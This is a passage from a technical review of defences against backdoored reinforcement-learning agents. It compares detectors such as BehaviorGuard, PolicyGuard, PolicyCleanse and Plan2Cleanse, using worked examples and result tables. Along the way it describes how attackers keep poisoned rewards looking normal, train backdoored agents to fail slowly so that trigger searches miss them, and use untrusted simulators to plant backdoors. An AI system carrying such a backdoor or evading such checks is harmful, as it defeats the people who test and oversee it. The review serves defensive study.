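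Yu and colleagues also tested the safe-subspace projection on Breakout. It raised the return under attack from 33.1 to 220.7, but without a trigger it lowered the return from 445.3 to 212.2. Yu and colleagues may have fitted the projection on too few states. For a comparison of running times, they used ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps, or no more than 20,000 states, while Bharti and colleagues used up to about 37,000 in Breakout. If the main test also used only ten episodes, the projection probably discarded information that the policy needed.

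In competitive two-player games, the backdoor had the opposite effect, making the drift scores less varied than those of clean policies. BehaviorGuard's basic score had an AUC of only 0.80 to 0.84 there. Adding a measure of how quickly the density of the scores changes raised the AUC to between 0.96 and 0.98.

### Backdoors that leave the reward looking normal

Some defences find backdoors by looking for unusual rewards, and an attacker can exploit this. In a small example from Bharti and colleagues, an agent can move left, which earns nothing immediately and then 1 at every later step, or right, which earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.99, going left is worth 99 and going right is worth 1. A single trigger that makes the agent go right therefore raises its reward above the usual level at that step. A reward monitor could detect the missing rewards from the next step on,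 but by then the agent could not return to the better path.

An attacker can also limit how far the poisoned training rewards depart from normal ones. Yu and colleagues tested such an attack against BehaviorGuard and two older defences, BIRD and SHINE, which reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy. They measured recovery as

(defended return − attacked return) / (clean return − attacked return),

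so that 1 means full recovery. With the constrained rewards, SHINE's recovery was 0.72, compared with 1.07 on ordinary attacks, and BIRD's was 0.64, compared with 0.88. BehaviorGuard, which doesn't use rewards, reached 1.09.

### Which policy supplied BehaviorGuard's clean runs?

BehaviorGuard's means, standard deviations and thresholds all come from what Yu and colleagues call "clean executions". They don't specify whether these are trigger-free runs of the suspect policy or runs of a separate policy without a backdoor.

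The paper's threat model suggests that the clean reference episodes come from the suspect policy, because the defender has only the finished policy and can't retrain it. The paper also suggests building the reference from a limited number of offline interactions or from old logs, and warns that the detector may need recalibration after a policy update.

Yu and colleagues' central claim suggests that the reference came from a separate policy. They report that backdoored policies show behavioural drift "even in the absence of triggers", and they illustrate this by comparing them with clean policies. A reference taken from the suspect policy can't reveal such drift, because its own trigger-free runs define what counts as normal. But the published text doesn't make clear whether the experiments used a separate policy, the suspect policy or both.

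If the reference comes from the suspect policy, a user who has a safe place to run it can set up BehaviorGuard. But its threshold would flag about 5% of new trigger-free runs whether or not the policy had a backdoor, so an alarm before any trigger appears is weak evidence of one.

If the reference comes from a separate clean policy, BehaviorGuard might find a backdoor before any trigger appears, but a user who has a clean policy may not need the suspect one. Two clean policies can also play differently. In the Breakout example, suppose a second clean policy goes left with an average probability of 0.60 and right with 0.20, with the same standard deviations as before. Its average drift score would be 2.5 instead of 1.5, which is 2 standard deviations too high even though the policy has no backdoor. The user would need several clean policies to learn how much they normally differ.

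The same question arises for *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), which fits a Gaussian process to 20,000 episodes. A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty grows as its input moves away from the data it learned from. Guo and Huang describe the reference as the suspicious policy's own normal behaviour, but also report keeping all the policies they evaluated out of the detector's training. If so, they tested whether a reference from some policies works for others, which is a different and probably harder task. The average AUROC was about 0.86. The detector did about as well when the attacker attached a separate malicious policy and a rule for switching to it, an attack that need not leave any trace in the original network's neurons.

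### Collecting clean episodes after training

The table shows how much clean data each defence used and what the user must have access to. BehaviorGuard's figure comes from the comparison of running times.

| Defence | Clean data | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-subspace projection | Up to about 37,000 states (Breakout) | Observations |
| Neuron ranges | 10,000 episodes | Neuron activity |
| BehaviorGuard | 1,000 episodes | Action probabilities |
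| PolicyGuard | 20,000 episodes | Observations and actions |

A user with a trusted simulator or a closed test site could collect clean episodes, but the vendor is a poor source because it may be the attacker. Yu and colleagues allow logs from live operation, but these may already contain triggers. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) lists clean data as a requirement of both the projection and the neuron-based detector, and proposes a search for triggers that doesn't need it.

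A defender can collect clean episodes after training, an advantage that a filter on poisoned training data lacks. In these threat models, the attacker may control the whole training process, so the defender has no training data known to be clean. The voting method of Wu and colleagues needs no clean reference, but it does need the training data. After training, an attacker who wants to use a sticker has to put it where the car can see it, and a fence around the test site may be enough to prevent that. The policy is also frozen by then, so the reference stays valid for longer.

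This advantage disappears if the trigger can occur without the attacker. If a pattern of shadows activates the backdoor and appears in one out of 1,000 episodes, 1,000 test episodes have a 63% chance of including it. A single such episode would hardly move a percentile threshold, but a more common trigger could.

Keeping the test site free of triggers can also make it too different from the real world. If no deer crosses the test track, a deer on a public road may set off a false alarm in a detector that monitors neurons or actions. The projection could be more dangerous, because it may remove part of the deer from the image the driving policy receives.

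## Searching a suspect policy for triggers without clean data

A defence that learns from clean episodes raises an alarm when something looks unusual. Plan2Cleanse, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, needs no clean episodes. The defender runs the suspect policy in a simulator and searches for a sequence of events that makes the policy fail. An unusual event that the policy handles safely, such as a deer on the road that the car avoids, therefore causes no alarm. The search can also find a trigger even if every event in it looks ordinary.

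The method mainly targets backdoors like those in *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021), which were built for games between two simulated robots. The trigger is a series of movements by the opponent, after which the backdoored robot acts to lose as quickly as possible. The trigger lowered its win rate by 17% to 37%. Further training weakened these backdoors but did not remove them.

### Training an opponent to find the trigger

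*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) searches for such triggers with reinforcement learning. It freezes the suspect policy and trains a second agent to play against it. The second agent's reward is the negative of the suspect's, so it learns the movements that reduce the suspect's reward most. In each game, the second agent moves for 10 steps, or 40 with the four-legged Ant robots. It then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's reward, because a triggered robot takes a while to fail. The program counts a trigger as found if a human-shaped suspect falls or an Ant suspect's total reward is unusually low.

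In each of four games, Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents and classified all of them correctly. Zero false alarms among 50 clean agents is still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. A search of 1,000 training rounds took about two and a half hours.

Repairing a backdoored agent involves replacing its actions in the lost games with better ones and retraining it on a mixture of corrected and normal games. This takes about two more hours and requires access to the network's parameters.

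### How tree search works

Plan2Cleanse replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. The search tries out sequences of actions in a simulator and spends most of its trials on the sequences that have worked best so far. It records them in a tree whose root is the current state and whose branches are actions. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review, divides each trial into four phases:

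1. Selection: start at the root and follow promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: add a new action there.
3. Simulation: play on from the new state with some simple rule and record the result.
4. Backpropagation: use the result to update the value of every action on the path.

The trials continue until a fixed budget runs out. In Plan2Cleanse, the branches are the opponent's actions, and the frozen policy responds to each one. The search looks for the opponent's sequence with the highest expected value of

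Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · (−rₜ),

where rₜ is the suspect policy's reward at step t and γ is the discount factor.

A robot's joint can take infinitely many positions, so Plan2Cleanse needs a rule for choosing which to try. It borrows one from *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Spaces Using Voronoi Optimistic Optimization* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020). Each action tried has a Voronoi cell, the set of possible actions closer to it than to any other tried action. With a fixed probability, the search picks the next action at random from the whole range. Otherwise it picks one from the cell of the best action so far. That cell shrinks as the search tries more actions nearby, so the search gradually narrows in on the best region.

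In an invented example, the opponent moves one arm to a position between −1 (down) and 1 (up), and the backdoor activates when the arm goes up and then down. The suspect robot earns 1 per step at full speed, less when it slows down and nothing after a fall. Each trial lasts four steps, and the opponent moves only in the first two. Without discounting, a trial in which the robot runs at full speed throughout scores −4.

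| Trial | First action | Second action | Robot's rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −4.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | −3.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 1, 0.3, 0, 0 | −1.3 |

The search chooses the actions in the first two trials at random. Their first actions are −0.5 and 0.6, and the boundary between the two cells is halfway, at 0.05, so the cell of the better action, 0.6, runs from 0.05 to 1. Trial 3 takes its first action, 0.7, from this cell. Trial 4 keeps 0.7 and tries a new second action, and the robot falls.

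The value of starting with 0.7 is the negated reward of the first step plus the best result found after it:

−1 + max(−1.5, −0.3) = −1.3.

An average would give −1.9 and partly hide the fall. But Kim and colleagues designed the maximum rule for deterministic environments, where the same actions always have the same result. If results are partly random, the maximum can come from a single unlucky game rather than a reliable trigger.

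The search succeeded here because raising the arm already slowed the robot slightly, which steered later trials towards raised positions. If nothing changed until the whole trigger was complete, the search would be little better than guessing. For a trigger of ten actions that must each fall within a particular tenth of its range, a random guess would succeed once in 10 billion tries.

### Replaying the candidates

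Plan2Cleanse replays promising sequences and accepts only those that reliably cause a failure. If a harmless sequence coincided with a fall in 2% of games, the agent would fall in all of three independent replays about eight times in a million.

For Humanoid, failure means a fall, as in PolicyCleanse. For Ant, it means the suspect's loss is more than four standard deviations above the median for 500 random sequences, with the standard deviation estimated from medians. If the losses followed a bell curve, about one random sequence in 32,000 would pass this test by chance. The experiments allowed each method up to 500,000 episodes, so about 16 sequences could pass without the replays.

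Chen and colleagues ran the full procedure on clean policies and found no valid triggers in any environment. They also found no false positives in 100,000 episodes with noise added to the reward. Their results table lists a third check, a "normal agent" with a detection rate of zero, but this agent is the backdoored policy run without its trigger. That result shows that the policy did not fail spontaneously, but it doesn't test whether the search would wrongly flag a clean policy.

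### Detection rates

The main tests used races between two Ant or two Humanoid robots, and a simulated mobile phone network. In the network, the policy assigns phones to base stations and controls their power, and the attacker's phone sends a sequence of misleading signal measurements. A trigger counts as valid if it disconnects a normal phone that had a stable signal. Chen and colleagues trained ten backdoored policies per environment and ran each method from 500 random seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table shows the percentage of searches that found at least one valid trigger.

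| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6 | 59.5 | 94.6 |
| Humanoid | 3.0 | 60.9 | 99.7 |
| Network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| Network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0 | 48.4 | 90.6 |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5 | 12.1 | 73.5 |

The largest gain, 61.4 percentage points, is in the last row. In the easiest network setting, PolicyCleanse was slightly ahead, although the paper's text describes Plan2Cleanse as better throughout. On Ant, PolicyCleanse barely beat random search, so its trained opponent added almost nothing.

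A defender can repeat a failed search with a new seed. If the searches were independent and equally likely to succeed on every policy, Plan2Cleanse would need four runs to have a more than 99% chance of finding a trigger in the hardest setting, and PolicyCleanse would need 36. Much of Plan2Cleanse's advantage may therefore be that it needs less searching, and PolicyCleanse did reach about 80% on Humanoid in its own paper, with three times as many episodes. But PolicyCleanse's results in the hardest setting had a standard deviation of 13.3 points, which was more than their average, so it may find almost nothing on some policies, however often the defender repeats it.

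Chen and colleagues also report that Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 simulated steps per trigger on Humanoid, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. A full candidate lasts 10 steps, so 46 steps cover fewer than five full candidates. The first few candidates are nearly random, so this average is hard to reconcile with random search's 3% success rate after 1,000 episodes. The average may include many triggers found after the first.

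### Covering parts of the screen

In the Atari games, the trigger is a small patch in the image, and Plan2Cleanse uses a simpler search that doesn't involve the reward. It divides each frame into 49 squares, paints over one at a time to match its surroundings, and checks whether the policy's action changes. If exactly one square changes the action, that square gets a vote. The square with the most votes after many frames is the suspected trigger location.

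This version only works if some of the frames already contain the trigger, so it can't find a trigger before the attacker has used it. In the detection test, the trigger appeared in 10% of the frames.

The test for false alarms was also close. A clean policy that received images with the same kind of patch produced 18 votes in 1,000 frames, nine of them for one square. The published rule accepts a square if it has more votes than any other, so this clean policy would probably count as backdoored. Chen and colleagues dismiss the result because nine votes are less than 1% of the frames. But for one of the real backdoors, the correct square received only 14 votes, or 1.4% if that test also used 1,000 frames.

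### Replacing actions during the run

Plan2Cleanse can also protect a running policy. It compares each of the opponent's actions with the triggers it has found. If an action is close enough to a trigger, it starts another tree search, this time for an action that increases the policy's reward. On Humanoid, it simulates 500 short futures of four or five steps (the paper gives both figures). It adds small random changes to the policy's first few actions in each future, then lets the policy continue unchanged. The robot carries out the first action of the best future. The policy's original action is among the candidates, so the search can keep it if it finds nothing better.

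With the trigger present, the Humanoid agent won 34.7% of its games without a defence, 39.7% after PolicyCleanse's retraining and 53.3% with Plan2Cleanse. A clean agent won 47.0%, so removing the backdoor's effect probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Looking ahead in a simulator may improve any policy, so a clean agent with the same look-ahead would have been a useful comparison. On Ant, retraining did better, winning 40.3% of games compared with 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse. In the phone network, Plan2Cleanse restored the average data rate to more than 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a clean policy.

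In Pong, where each game ended after the first point, the average score rose from 0.03 to 0.95. In Breakout, it rose from 16.3 to 20.5, compared with 22.9 when no trigger was present. The safe-subspace projection, which used clean data, did slightly better in both games (0.97 and 21.5).

Planning at every suspicious step takes time. In the phone network, 50 simulated steps took an average of 26 milliseconds, fast enough for that application. Planning in Humanoid requires at least 2,000 simulated steps per decision, which would take about a second at the same speed and may be too long for a robot that has begun to fall.

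### What each defence requires

The next table is based on Chen and colleagues' comparison of defences. Neural Cleanse is a method from image classification that reconstructs the trigger, and "neuron ranges" is Vyas and colleagues' activation-based detector.

| Defence | Access to the network | Retraining | Clean data | Triggers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-subspace projection | No | No | Yes | Altered observations |
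| Neuron ranges | Yes | No | Yes | Altered observations |
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Altered observations |
| BIRD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| SHINE | Yes | Yes | No | Both |
| PolicyCleanse | Yes | Yes | No | Other agents' actions |
| Plan2Cleanse | No | No | No | Both |

Plan2Cleanse appears to need nothing only because the comparison has no columns for a simulator or a reward. The comparison also treats detection and repair as one task, although PolicyCleanse needs access to the network only for retraining. To search for triggers, both methods only have to run the policy.

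### Relying on a simulator

Searching in a simulator can reveal a trigger only if the simulator can reproduce that trigger. If the trigger is a sticker on a road sign and the simulator has no stickers, the search will not find it. The policy must also react in the simulator as it would in reality. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues point out in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* that tree search often assumes the simulator and the real world behave identically.

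Chen and colleagues expect their method to tolerate moderate inaccuracies, because it looks only a few steps ahead and mainly compares alternatives. Their experiments don't test this, since the search and the final evaluation used the same simulated environments, and the additional tests changed the reward but not the physics. The run-time search also relies on an assumption about how the opponent will behave next, which is another source of error.

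The simulator must also be trustworthy. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simulator's developer can use it to plant backdoors in agents trained there. A defender would therefore be unwise to accept a simulator from the vendor who supplied the suspect policy.

### Triggers that hardly affect the reward

The search also depends on the reward falling noticeably when the trigger appears, and results from the phone network suggest that weaker effects are harder to find. When phones were far from the normal base station, Plan2Cleanse found triggers in 72% of searches and PolicyCleanse in 40%. When phones were close to it, its strong signal masked the trigger's effect, which made detection harder, and the two methods performed about equally.

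Some harm doesn't affect the reward. For example, a backdoor might make a delivery robot photograph confidential documents and still arrive on time. Chen and colleagues suggest counting such behaviour as a failure, but the defender can only do this for behaviour they have anticipated.

Even when a trigger does lower the total reward, the search has to cover enough steps to detect the loss. In an example from Bharti and colleagues, a trigger raises the immediate reward, so it would appear to help the agent if the search stopped after one step. After ten steps, the triggered agent has earned 1 instead of 9.

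An attacker can exploit this delay. Guo and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about PolicyCleanse and trained the backdoored agent to fail more slowly. These backdoors escaped detection in all four games but were considerably less effective. The agents took 14% to 59% longer to fail, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene. A longer search might find these backdoors, but each trial would need more computation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can also miss rare triggers, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a policy is clean.

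### Planted backdoors and ordinary weaknesses

A sequence can make a policy fail even if nobody planted a backdoor. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) reports results for opponents trained against agents with no backdoors. In a game where one robot must run past another, an opponent that never stood up won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It won because its strange movements disrupted the other agent's network. A search for failures could find weaknesses like this one, and neither PolicyCleanse nor Plan2Cleanse has a separate test for whether somebody planted them.

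Both papers argue that their searches find real backdoors, because the searches found nothing on clean policies and the discovered sequences resemble the planted ones. Chen and colleagues measured this resemblance and found that the discovered sequences were 21% to 33% closer to the planted trigger than a clean agent's normal movements were. A better comparison would have been with sequences that defeat clean policies. In practice, a defender can't measure the resemblance, because that requires knowing the planted trigger.

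The lack of false positives may also be due to the short searches. On Humanoid, both methods search for sequences of only 10 steps, while the opponents in the 2019 study could act throughout the game. Searching for longer sequences might catch slower backdoors, but it might also uncover more weaknesses that are not backdoors.

The origin of a weakness often makes no difference to whether a robot should be deployed. A robot that falls whenever another one makes a certain ten-step movement is unsafe whether or not somebody planted the weakness. But if somebody did, that person knows the trigger and may use it, the policy may contain other backdoors, and the vendor's other products are suspect too. To accuse the vendor, a buyer would need more evidence than the search provides, such as poisoned episodes in the training data.
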